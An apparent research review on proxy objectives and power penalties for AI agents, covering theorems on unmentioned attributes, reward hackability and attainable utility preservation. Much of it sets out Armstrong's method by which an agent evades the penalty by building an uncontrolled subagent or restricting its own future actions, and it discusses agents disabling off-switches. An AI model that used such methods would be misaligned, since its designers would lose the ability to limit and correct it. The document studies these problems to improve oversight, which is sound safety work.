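| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 each | 6 each | 4 | 16 |
| All spare resources in use | 3.7 each | 6 each | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Equal split | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Full optimization | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

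Designers who stopped watching at the third stage would conclude that the proxy worked.

In this example, a proxy that includes more attributes does better. Fully optimizing one attribute gives a total utility of 10, two gives 14.1, three gives 17.3 and all four gives 20. Leaving out one attribute therefore lowers total utility by only 2.7, but the loss is this small because no attribute can fall below zero.

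### Why the unmentioned attributes fall

The first theorem says where the robot ends up. If the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it mentions, and if the world settles at some state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every unmentioned attribute k

Suppose some attribute that the proxy does not include were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the robot would not have finished optimizing.

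This does not yet show that people lose anything by it, since the gains elsewhere might be worth more. The second theorem says when the loss has no limit. Call optimization u-costly if it eventually brings utility down to u or below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two statements are equivalent:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every u, every proxy of this kind and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

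Compactness means, roughly, that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without eventually running out of resources or pushing utility below u. This tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute matters less to people or takes more resources to produce.

The second statement follows from compactness, which guarantees that among the feasible states with at least some terrible level of utility, such as −1,000, one has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can again lower attribute k a little and raise a mentioned attribute, as long as attribute k is above its floor. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state with a utility of −1,000 or more, so its own utility must be below −1,000. A robot that keeps raising the proxy will end up with utility below that level. Conversely, if the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is not compact for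 some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that the robot can optimize while utility keeps returning to u or above.

These trades can be very bad. In Neth's example of two goods, where 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, suppose the floor under y is −10 instead of zero. The optimizer then lowers y by 10 to raise x by about 0.07, from 4.25 to 4.32, and true value falls from 4.25 to about −5.7. This can't happen in the recommendation example, where pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, because the square of a negative number is positive.

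Neth objects that compactness is too strict. It excludes every utility function with a lower limit, yet a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a condition called Actual Balance: some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Together with the first theorem, this implies that full optimization leaves people worse off than they are today, but it does not determine how long that takes. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible states keep some unmentioned attribute above its floor. The optimizer then misses the best outcome but may still improve on the present.

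### Human control as an unmentioned attribute

The model applies to the objective R − λM if the attributes include the task results and several forms of human control, such as people's ability to shut the agent down, take their business elsewhere and make up their own minds. The agent's score rises with the task results. It also rises with the forms of control that M tracks, because M goes up when the agent takes those away. The forms that M doesn't track are the unmentioned attributes. For example, a supplier might come to rely on the shop agent's sales forecasts until it can't plan without them. The agent would then have profited by reducing the supplier's independence, and a penalty that counts only assets wouldn't count this loss.

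The first theorem implies that the agent uses up every untracked form of control. But the theorem assumes that lowering any attribute always frees something the agent can use to raise the proxy. For control, this means that every remaining bit must prevent some further gain. That is plausible for a supplier's bargaining power, but less plausible for an off switch that nobody intends to use, since disabling it would not sell any more goods.

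People also can't have less than no control, so the second theorem, with its unlimited losses, is a poor guide. Neth's Actual Balance condition fits better. It holds if M leaves out people's ability to shut the agent down and losing that ability would be worse than the present no matter what the agent delivered in return. One omission of that kind is enough to make full optimization harmful. The condition probably fails for the shop's influence over its customers' taste in shoes.

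Some forms of control are hard to include in any measure. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares its formal model of influence with three classic accounts of power. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as the ability to make people act differently than they otherwise would. Bachrach and Baratz added control of the agenda, which keeps some options from ever coming up. Lukes added the shaping of what people want, which leaves them with no grievance to report. The paper models the first two and leaves the third for future work. A penalty based on this model would therefore not count power that an AI system gained by shaping what people want, even though the people affected are least likely to complain about this form.

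Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe an ideal remedy, in which the robot keeps every attribute the proxy leaves out at its starting value. If the proxy equals true utility with those values held fixed, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Penalties on impact and power are attempts to approximate this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to get a robot to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Their other main remedy is for people to keep updating the objective.

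### What open channels cost a weak agent and a strong one

The theorems describe an agent that keeps optimizing however small the remaining gains. A real agent has to spend effort to gain power, and may find that the power isn't worth the effort. The following example is invented, with numbers chosen for simplicity.

An agent needs a total power of T = 4 to succeed at something, and success is worth 5 to it. Using a channel at level x costs x²/(2a), where a is the agent's ability. The square reflects the idea that the first gains in any channel are the easy ones. The penalty makes every measured channel too expensive to use, which leaves m open channels. The cheapest plan uses them equally, at a level of T/m each, and costs

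m × (T/m)² / (2a) = T² / (2am) = 8 / (am)

The agent goes ahead if this is less than 5. The penalty therefore stops it only when a × m is below 1.6.

| Open channels (m) | Cost at a = 0.5 | Cost at a = 1 | Cost at a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 0.8 |

Designers can leave three channels open and still stop the weakest agent. At a = 1, measuring one more channel, so that m falls from 2 to 1, raises the cost from 4 to 8 and stops the agent. If an agent's ability is above 1.6, designers can stop it only by measuring every channel. At a = 10, for example, the cost is only 0.8 with a single channel open.

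This simplest form of the argument about strong optimizers relies on several assumptions, including that success is all or nothing. Suppose instead that each unit of power is worth 1.25 to the agent, with no target to reach. The agent then gains power until another unit is no longer worthwhile, which happens at a total of 1.25 × a × m. Closing half of the open channels now halves the agent's power at any level of ability. A richer measure always helps in this version, although a tenfold rise in ability cancels the benefit of closing nine channels out of ten. Whether partial coverage is useless against a strong agent therefore depends on whether some fixed amount of power is enough to do the harm.

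The number of channels may not be fixed either. If the designers have closed every channel they know of, an agent with an ability of 10 needs to discover only one more, and it would give up as much as 4.2 to do so. An agent with an ability of 1 would have to discover two, and would give up at most 1 to find them.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a reason to expect more gaps as agents acquire more tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one aspect of the agent's work that can be good or bad, and that some fraction of tool pairs each add another. The number of aspects then grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of aspects it covers falls toward zero. For example, if every pair interacts, 10 tools involve at least 55 aspects and 100 tools at least 5,050. Evaluators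 who can check five aspects per tool would cover at most 91% of the aspects with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

It is uncertain how far this applies to power. Most combinations of tools probably give an agent no useful influence, and a measure based on results, such as how many people depend on the agent, could cover many combinations at once. The result of Wang and Huang's model is also milder than the first theorem, because their agent cares partly about its evaluation and partly about what its designers want. The agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured aspects but need not abandon them.

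### Costs also restrain AI agents

Cost holds back AI agents as well as human evaders, and this matters for the wider dispute about whether AI agents will seek power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that because things like power are useful, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad challenges that inference. In the illustration, power is worth 5 to every agent, but an agent for which a × m is below 1.6 does not seek it.

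To gain power, an AI agent may have to use computing time, spend money it could have spent on its task, or risk being noticed and shut down. Proponents of the argument about strong optimizers can accept this, but their argument depends on these burdens shrinking as the agent becomes more capable, and some shrink much more readily than others. A more capable agent can write software and compare plans using fewer resources, but it may not be able to speed up the construction of a factory or do without the signature of an official who has been told to refuse. If its rivals and overseers improve at the same rate, it may not gain any advantage over them.

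If costs do not fall with ability, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies. An agent whose a stays at 1 in every channel faces a cost of 8 with one channel open, however clever it becomes in other ways, so the penalty stops it.

Realistically, ability differs between channels, and the plan that takes the least effort then requires an effort of T² divided by twice the sum of the a values for the open channels. Suppose three channels are open, with a at 10 for writing software and at 0.5 for each of two channels that need other people's consent. The sum is 11 and the required effort is about 0.7. Closing the software channel reduces the sum to 1 and raises the required effort to 8, which stops the agent even though two channels remain open. An incomplete penalty can therefore still work against a capable agent if it covers the channels that capability makes easy. The designers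 would have to know which channels those are, and persuasion is a doubtful case because it needs other people's consent but a more capable agent may be better at getting it.

This model fits Tarsney's point that power-seeking is easier to predict in agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since they give up little to get power compared with what they gain from it.

### When a measure cannot be gamed

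A designer might hope for a measure so well chosen that optimizing it could never backfire, even if it left some things out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define this property and show how rare it is. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the total rewards that policy π can expect under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

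J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable. This is uninteresting when they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically, or when one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms, and the same arithmetic works for three channels of power. Suppose that money, computing and persuasion each give an agent one unit of power, and that it either uses a channel or doesn't. A measure that counts only money can rank plans in the wrong order. A plan that uses computing and persuasion has a measured power of 0 and an actual power of 2, while a plan that uses only money scores 1 on both. A measure that counts both money and computing can produce ties, but it never reverses a ranking, because persuasion adds at most one unit.

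That safety disappears once the agent can act at random. If the agent uses money with probability one half, its expected measured power and expected actual power are both 0.5. If it uses persuasion with certainty, its measured power is 0 and its actual power is 1, so the measure ranks this option lower even though it gives the agent more power.

The general theorem is that any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on a set of policies are equivalent if the set contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with all the slight variations on it. In the proof, expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less, so policies with equal reward lie on flat surfaces in the space of these frequencies. If the surfaces for the two functions are not parallel, some small change of policy raises one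 reward and lowers the other. If they are parallel, the two rankings are either identical or exactly opposite, and opposite rankings are also hackable.

Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because each of these sets also contains an open set. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable but not equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line.

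For a power penalty, the two functions to compare are the objective the designers intended, R − λ × (actual power), and the one they wrote, R − λM. The theorem applies if the world has finitely many states and actions and both objectives can be written as rewards for actions in states. If neither objective is trivial and they rank even one pair of policies differently, then an agent that can choose any policy has some change of policy available that raises the written objective and lowers the intended one. An incomplete measure of power will nearly always cause the two objectives to rank some pair of policies differently.

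Comparing M with actual power alone would not be enough. The measure that counts money and computing passes that test when channels are all or nothing. But it is zero for both an agent that does nothing and one that relies on persuasion, and the task score then breaks the tie in favor of persuasion.

The theorem proves that a harmful change exists, but not that the agent will find it or that the harm will be large. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, partly because it also counts harmless cases, such as an excellent policy that has a low proxy score and that optimization would be unlikely to find. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a looser requirement, that the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that some existing policy encounters. Hacking then means that optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower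 than under the existing policy, a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states formally. By that standard, an agent that gained a little uncounted influence while doing its job much better would not be hacking. This standard is closer to what most designers would care about, but a measure can meet it and still leave some channels of influence uncounted.

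A perfect definition of power wouldn't be enough either, because the agent has to predict how much power each plan will bring. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis from faulty objectives to faulty predictions. It proves that on large sets of policies, an inaccurate model of the world essentially always ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Unlike with reward functions, restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee that a safe but inexact model exists. The paper does find a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while keeping the errors below a chosen size.

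### Counting every channel at the wrong rate

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies fail because they omit attributes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy might be unsafe even if it omits none. The paper studies proxies that rise with every attribute but trade attributes off at different rates than people do.

Assume that the possible combinations of attributes are bounded. The frontier is the set of combinations in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that there is a proxy of this kind whose full optimization brings people's value down to η or below exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. In one of their examples, an agent buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. Its proxy rewards both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but the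 agent may still serve as many meals as possible to customers with no satisfaction. That point is on the frontier because raising satisfaction would mean fewer meals, and some proxy that rewards both attributes ranks it highest.

The four-attribute example shows that including an attribute in the proxy can help only a little if its weight is too low. Full optimization gives a total utility of about 15.5 when the proxy includes diversity and well-being at a tenth of their proper weight, compared with 14.1 when it omits them.

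For a power penalty, though, underweighting a channel is easier to fix than omitting it. In the shop example, persuading the rival's owner brought five more units of actual power than honest shopkeeping, and M counted none of them. If M counted them at a tenth of their real size, the persuasion plan would have a measured power of 1.5, against 1 for running the shop well. Persuasion would still win at λ = 1, by 7.5 to 6, but the two plans would tie at λ = 4, and above that the agent would choose to run its own shop. When M omitted the channel entirely, raising λ could not change which plan won. But a λ large enough to correct for the underweighted channel also penalizes legitimate uses of all the other channels too heavily.

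Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that are almost entirely accurate. In one example, an agent controls two railroad switches, and its values match people's in three of the four possible settings. In the fourth, the trains collide, and the agent rates that setting highest, so it causes the collision. They prove that in a continuous world, any test that tolerates errors, however rare, will pass some disastrous proxy. The proof builds this proxy from the true values by, among other changes, adding a narrow spike at the worst possible state.

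They point out that such a proxy is not natural, and that they have shown only that disastrous proxies exist. Estimating how likely these proxies are would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce. For a power measure, the risk depends on the chance that it makes a serious underestimate anywhere among the plans the agent can find, because even a very rare error is enough if the agent searches for it.

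## An agent that builds a helper its penalty does not count

A penalty that works from a list of channels can always miss one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), a penalty that needs no such list. AUP was designed mainly to keep an agent with a faulty objective from doing irreversible damage before its designers could correct it. But it also works as a measure of power, since an agent that could suddenly do much better at many unrelated goals has probably gained power, whatever the channel.

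### How AUP measures power

The designers pick a set of auxiliary goals, which they use only for measurement and don't want the agent to pursue. The attainable utility of each goal is the score the agent could expect if it dropped its task and pursued that goal as well as possible from now on. AUP compares the attainable utilities after an action with those after doing nothing for one turn, and adds up the differences:

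Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, ∅)| + …

Here s is the current state, a is the action and ∅ is the do-nothing action. Q₁(s, a) is the attainable utility of the first auxiliary goal if the agent takes action a and then pursues that goal perfectly. The full objective is

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where Scale(s) is the sum of the attainable utilities after doing nothing. Dividing by it keeps the units of the auxiliary goals from affecting the result.

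Suppose the shop agent has two auxiliary goals, owning delivery vans and collecting customers' addresses. With invented scores, its options might look like this:

| Action | Attainable score, vans | Attainable score, addresses | Penalty | Penalty / Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Run its own shop well | 41 | 61 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Talk the rival's owner into following its advice | 65 | 85 | 50 | 0.5 |
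| Buy the rival shop | 70 | 90 | 60 | 0.6 |

A measure that counted only assets gave persuasion and honest shopkeeping the same score. AUP penalizes persuasion 25 times as heavily as shopkeeping, without anyone having to list persuasion specifically. It does so because an agent whose advice the rival follows could use that influence to get the rival's vans.

AUP penalizes losses of attainable utility as well as gains. Losses matter because an agent that breaks a machine can no longer do what the machine was for. Turner and colleagues use shutdown to explain why gains matter too. If an agent expects to be switched off unless it hides, hiding raises its attainable utilities compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

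### Two baselines

On each turn, the formula above compares acting with not acting, which is called the stepwise inaction baseline. The alternative, the inaction baseline, compares the present state with the one that would exist if the agent had never acted.

The inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that is about to destroy it. Had the robot never acted, the vase would be gone, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase survives. It may therefore rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once. It also guarantees that doing nothing incurs no penalty, because when a is ∅, every difference in the formula is Q(s, ∅) − Q(s, ∅), which is zero.

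The measure is poor at detecting delayed effects when it looks only one turn ahead. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two turns, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per turn. At a discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch now gives an attainable utility of 250. Waiting a turn gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the second turn. The measured change is only 1, even though the action determines whether the agent keeps running. Turner and colleagues therefore add rollouts, in which the agent imagines doing nothing for several turns after each option and compares the attainable utilities at the end. By then the agent is still running only if it disabled the switch, so the penalty is large.

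Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves between squares. The agent had to do its task without pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, an ordinary agent failed the first three tests, while AUP with the stepwise baseline and rollouts passed all five. The version with the inaction baseline put the vase back, and the version that penalized only losses disabled the off-switch. They also found that as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. These results are encouraging for such a simple formula, but the agents could only move in four directions or wait, so none of them could build anything.

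### A second robot and a teleporter

In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had designed impact penalties of his own, describes a robot that can build a helper. The robot earns 1 point for standing on a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. Glowing squares sit in alcoves along one wall, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on. Teleportation represents great power, which the designers don't want the robot to have. They give AUP a single auxiliary goal, which awards a large number of points, Ω, for standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting.

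A robot that is k moves from a glowing square has an attainable utility of Ωγ^(k+1), where γ is the discount rate. The robot starts two moves away. If Ω is 100 and γ is 0.95, its attainable utility is 85.7, and a step closer would raise it to about 90.3. The penalty for that step is about 4.5, far more than the blue button is worth. The penalty for a step away is nearly as large. The penalty therefore keeps the robot two moves from the nearest glowing square as it zigzags down the whole corridor, and it presses the blue button without ever learning to teleport.

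Now suppose the robot can use nearby parts to assemble a subagent, a second robot that acts for the first one's goal. The first robot stays two moves from a glowing square while it builds. Its fastest way to the red button is still to walk to that square itself, so its attainable utility is 85.7 before, during and after the assembly, and the penalty for each step is zero. Once the subagent is ready, the first robot does nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty. The subagent steps onto the glowing square and teleports to the blue button. The first robot gets the point because the task score counts any robot on the button. This is the better plan whenever walking would take at least three turns longer than building.

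In Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), the order of assembly keeps a newly activated subagent from helping the agent to the red button or getting in its way. The agent first builds the subagent without legs. It then programs the subagent to do nothing for its first two turns and after that to do whatever the agent would like. It attaches the legs last. Because of the two idle turns, the subagent can't affect how quickly the agent would reach the button, so activating it changes no attainable utility either, even though the subagent can do anything two turns later.

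The trick depends on how attainable utility is calculated under AUP. The agent imagines changing its own goal while the rest of the world, including the subagent, carries on as programmed. Because the agent writes the subagent's program, it can make the subagent respond to the imagined change in a way that keeps the attainable utility constant. The change never actually happens, so the subagent can behave quite differently in practice.

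Rollouts, which compare states after the agent has followed some test policy for several turns, don't necessarily help. The agent can program the subagent to preserve the agent's attainable utility as long as the agent follows the test policy, and to act freely once the agent departs from it. The penalty is then zero, because the calculation assumes the agent follows the policy. In reality the agent does nothing, so the subagent is free as soon as the test policy would have called for an action. The exception is the test policy Turner and colleagues used, which is to do nothing. The agent then behaves the same way in the test and in reality, so the subagent can't distinguish them and never becomes completely free.

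Armstrong also gives a general argument. It assumes that the agent can build the subagent in a single action, and that the subagent can observe the agent and dismantle itself. It also assumes that no auxiliary goal would do better under the subagent's own plans than under the agent's best efforts. The agent instructs the subagent to dismantle itself on the next turn if the agent starts pursuing an auxiliary goal, and otherwise to work on the task. Each attainable utility, Q, is calculated for a case in which the agent does start pursuing an auxiliary goal. The subagent dismantles itself in all of those cases, so each Q is the same as if the agent had done nothing, and the penalty is exactly zero.

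The conclusion follows from the assumptions. The doubtful assumption is that the agent builds the machine in a single action. A real agent would have to work step by step, and a half-built machine might already change what the agent could achieve. Armstrong expects that a superintelligent agent could usually find a way around this problem, because nobody has shown that it would be impossible. He concedes that this part of his argument is the most open to criticism.

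### The inaction baseline restrains the subagent a little

Under the inaction baseline, the agent can't cancel the penalty by sitting still, since the comparison is always with a world in which it never acted. The illustrated post works through this case in a different gridworld. The red button is now an ordinary button eight turns away from the agent, and the auxiliary goal pays 1 point the first time any robot steps on it. If the agent never acts, its attainable utility stays at γ⁸, or about 0.66 at a discount rate of 0.95. Armstrong begins with a penalty on gains only:

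D = max(0, V − γ⁸)

where V is the agent's present attainable utility. The agent pays nothing as long as it stays at least eight squares from the red button.

A short corridor leads to the blue button, but it passes too close to the red one. The only route open to the agent is a winding corridor that takes 28 turns. A subagent can take the short corridor in 9. If building the subagent takes n turns and the discount rate is γ, the agent scores γ²⁸ by walking and γ^(n+9) by building, so building is better if it takes under 19 turns. With five turns of building and a discount rate of 0.95, the agent scores about 0.238 by walking and 0.488 by building.

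The subagent walks past the red button without triggering the penalty. When it is one square away, it could score 0.95 on the auxiliary goal by stepping sideways. But V is the score the agent itself could get, and it stays at 0.66 because the agent is still eight turns from the button and cannot direct the subagent.

In a variation, the penalty favors building a subagent. The first version has a one-way door in front of the blue button that cuts off the way back to the red one, so an agent that goes through it gains no access to the red button. The variation removes this door, so even the winding route ends too close to the red button, and the agent incurs a penalty whichever way it walks. It incurs none if it stays at home and sends a subagent. A higher λ, which should make the agent more cautious, therefore gives it a stronger reason to build the subagent.

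The subagent still isn't entirely free. Suppose the red button lies across the short corridor, so that any robot going that way has to step on it. As the subagent approaches the button, the agent's best plan for the auxiliary goal is to wait for it to arrive, and V rises from about 0.70 to 1. The agent is penalized for that increase, so it will program the subagent to go the long way around. The penalty restricts the agent's ability to press the red button quickly, but it restricts only whether the subagent presses it. Armstrong describes this as a move from "do not have the power to do" to "do not do".

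The weaker rule can constrain a subagent very little. In another variation, the auxiliary goal gives a reward only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. A subagent can cross the button, pause there for one extra turn and leave the auxiliary score unchanged. The agent can't do the same, because its attainable utility rises as it approaches the button, whatever it intends to do there.

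This seriously weakens a power penalty. Designers measure an agent's ability because they can't foresee all the harmful things it might do with it. A subagent that only has to leave certain scores unchanged may become extremely powerful, as long as it doesn't use its power on the few things the auxiliary goals describe.

### Why the designers can't simply count the subagent

The obvious remedy is to add the subagent's attainable utility to the agent's. The subagent's attainable utility was 0.95 when it stood next to the red button, so a penalty that included it would have detected the plan.

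To do this, the designers would have to specify what a subagent is and what it could have done instead. Armstrong's counterexample is a boulder. The subagent in the short corridor only has to move in a straight line and land on the blue button, so a boulder that the agent sets rolling would do just as well. As the boulder passes the red button, its attainable utility would be the score it could get if it decided to turn south. But a boulder can't decide to turn, and its momentum keeps it going straight, just as the subagent's hardwired program does. If the definition covered the robot but not the boulder, the agent could use boulders instead. Covering both would seem to require counting every object the agent has ever moved.

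Armstrong had discussed this difficulty in 2016, in *Tackling the subagent problem*. He called building a powerful subagent with the same goal in a sense the ultimate convergent instrumental goal, meaning a step that would help with almost any aim. Such a subagent also gets around restrictions as different as a limit on the resources an AI may use and an order to stay in one place. He wrote that if the definition of a subagent is imperfect, the AI can create one that the definition doesn't cover. This is the nearest unblocked strategy again, applied to the definition of a helper. The FCC's attribution rules for sidecar companies had a similar weakness, though the FCC at least knew which companies held licenses.

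One reader of the illustrated post suggested that AUP fails because it doesn't distinguish subagents from people. If the designers penalized any rise in how well an auxiliary goal was going, without comparing it to what would happen if the agent did nothing, the agent would have a reason to hold back humans who were getting good at that goal. The reader thought a robust penalty would need something like the rules societies use to assign responsibility. For example, whether a parent is responsible for a vase that a child breaks may depend on the child's age. Turner disagreed and called responsibility a red herring. In his view, impact is about how much an agent's ability to get what it wants changes, which is a simple concept even if the formula for it isn't right yet. He may be right about the concept, but a formula based on the agent's own ability would still have to deal with what the agent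 achieves through things it has set in motion and no longer controls.

### Giving up control

To escape the penalty on gains, the agent has to build a subagent that it can't command. If a subagent standing next to the red button obeyed when the agent shouted "go south", the agent could have the button pressed in one turn. Its attainable utility would then be 0.95, and it would incur the penalty. AUP correctly counts an obedient subagent's power as part of the agent's own.

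The agent also has to give up control of the subagent early. If the subagent were nearly finished and still reprogrammable, the agent's ability to change its program might count as power. So Armstrong's agent hardwires the instructions before it attaches the legs. For the inaction baseline, the subagent's instructions are to do nothing until it sees that the agent isn't pursuing the auxiliary goal, and after that to do what it likes within the remaining restrictions.

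People who use front companies generally want to keep control of them. Nexstar kept its hold on Mission through contracts, and a measure like AUP would have counted that control. A human owner who gave up all control would risk losing the business. An agent that cares only about its task score loses nothing by giving up control, as long as the subagent reliably does the task. This is easy to arrange in a gridworld. In other settings, an agent that wasn't sure how its subagent would behave would have a reason to keep some control, and the penalty would then apply.

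After the release, AUP's reading of the agent is in a sense accurate, because the agent can no longer do much. It exercised its power when it wrote the program, and the stepwise comparison measured zero at that moment.

Subagents are the clearest case of a more general problem. AUP measures what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can lower the reading by restricting its own future actions. Suppose the robot in the second gridworld could lock its steering so that it couldn't turn while walking. It could then go straight down the short corridor past the red button, because it would no longer be able to reach the button. No second robot is involved, so a perfect definition of a subagent wouldn't help.

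### The penalty on lost power survives

The half of AUP that penalizes decreases in attainable utility still works under the inaction baseline. Armstrong considers a penalty that applies only if the agent's attainable utility falls below the baseline, and changes the gridworld so that the red button is 15 turns away. Suppose the subagent has no legs, so the agent must give up its own to make the subagent mobile. If the subagent is independent, the agent can no longer reach the red button or have anyone else press it. The agent's attainable utility drops from 0.46 to zero, and the penalty covers the full difference.

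Sending the subagent to the red button in time doesn't solve the problem. The button gives its reward only once, so after the subagent presses it, there is nothing left to attain and the penalties begin. The agent can avoid them by making the subagent obedient. It can then send the subagent past the red button to the blue one without penalty, because it could have ordered the subagent to stop at the red button on the way. But an agent with an obedient subagent hasn't lost any power, so the penalty has worked as intended.

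Relative reachability, an earlier penalty that counts only losses in the agent's ability to reach other states, therefore remains effective against subagents under this baseline. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability. AUP was meant to limit an agent's power, while relative reachability was meant to ensure the agent kept enough of it. Under the stepwise baseline, neither penalty remains effective, because an agent incurs no penalty when it does nothing.

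AUP as Turner and colleagues wrote it penalizes both gains and losses, so the agent needs a subagent that it doesn't control to escape the penalty on gains, and one that it does control to escape the penalty on losses. Armstrong's solution is to give the agent partial control of the subagent. If the agent starts eight turns from the red button and gives away its legs, the subagent must stay close enough to press the button on request, but must always take exactly eight turns to do it. He compares this to keeping very little cash in his pocket while carrying a bank card. In the extreme version, the agent sits in a box inside a subagent that has promised to obey its orders in certain circumstances, but the agent never gives any.

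With many auxiliary goals, the subagent would have to get many of these balances right at once. Armstrong replies that the subagent is intelligent and can manage constraints that would defeat a simple machine. He also argues that the penalty needn't be zero, because almost any useful action has some penalty and the subagent only has to incur a smaller one than the alternatives. He adds that he is only human and still found ways around the penalty in some cases. That supports the worry about stronger optimizers, but it also suggests that finding this loophole depended more on understanding the formula than on an enormous search. His gridworlds also place the parts for a capable robot next to the agent.

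### Turner's replies and a doubt about the subagent's freedom

Turner accepted the argument. In the discussion below *Appendix*, he wrote that the agent can make the formal measurement of its power stop tracking the power it can actually exert, and called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. He also pointed out that Armstrong had, without saying so, let the agent make requests of the subagent and give it programs that depend on what has happened so far. Armstrong replied that this came with the ability to manipulate anything in the neighboring squares. Turner agreed that the move was valid and only wanted it stated.

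He was more hopeful about a solution because an agent's own power, unlike human values, seemed to him like something researchers should be able to define cleanly. He compared the problem to the easier kind of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal because of a choice its designers made and could change. He then changed the formula himself in several steps.

The two also disagreed about whether a larger set of auxiliary goals would help. Armstrong thought a set rich enough to constrain the subagent would probably stop the agent from doing anything. Turner doubted this and proposed a counterexample, the set of all goals that are weighted sums of the pixels in the agent's camera image. Neither tested it in that exchange.

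Flo, who summarized the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, doubted that the subagent would be as free as Armstrong said. The subagent has to offset its own effects on the agent's attainable utilities to keep the penalty low, and Flo wasn't sure how much this would restrict it. Armstrong answered that the subagent has the same goal as the agent, including a penalty that refers only to the first agent, so it can grow as powerful as it likes while helping or weakening the first agent as needed. Flo replied that if the subagent was going to weaken the agent, building it would already incur a large penalty, unless the damage was reversible. Armstrong pointed to his later result that the subagent may need no restriction after its first action. This resolves Flo's objection under the stepwise baseline, but the restrictions remain under the inaction baseline.

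Flo's other doubt is about agents that can build things. Such an agent's best way to pursue an auxiliary goal might be to build a specialist for it. If a specialist is easier to build than an all-round subagent, putting effort into the all-round one could lower the attainable utility of every auxiliary goal, and the penalty might then deter the agent from building it. This can't happen in Armstrong's gridworlds, because walking to the red button (or to the teleporter) is always at least as good as building something to go there. It could happen if the agent has scarce materials and auxiliary goals best pursued by specialists. An agent with plenty of materials could build the all-round subagent now and still have enough for a specialist later, so its attainable utilities would barely change.

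## Successive repairs to the attainable utility penalty

Turner responded to the subagent argument mainly by changing the penalty formula. In a series of posts in 2020, he redesigned it in four steps, looking for a version that would work even for an agent far more capable than any person.

### The conjecture behind the redesigns

The original AUP penalized any change in attainable utility because it was meant to prevent all side effects. For very capable agents, Turner narrowed the aim to preventing catastrophes, meaning events that destroy many agents' ability to get what they want. His catastrophic convergence conjecture is that optimal policies for unaligned goals tend to cause catastrophes because of incentives to seek power. Roughly, a goal is unaligned if pursuing it optimally could mean doing something people don't want.

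The conjecture is that people who still control their future can get a good deal of what they value, whatever else has gone wrong. Another part of it is that an agent would realistically take that control away only to get power for its own goal. Turner allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that values harm for its own sake, or an AI that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war.

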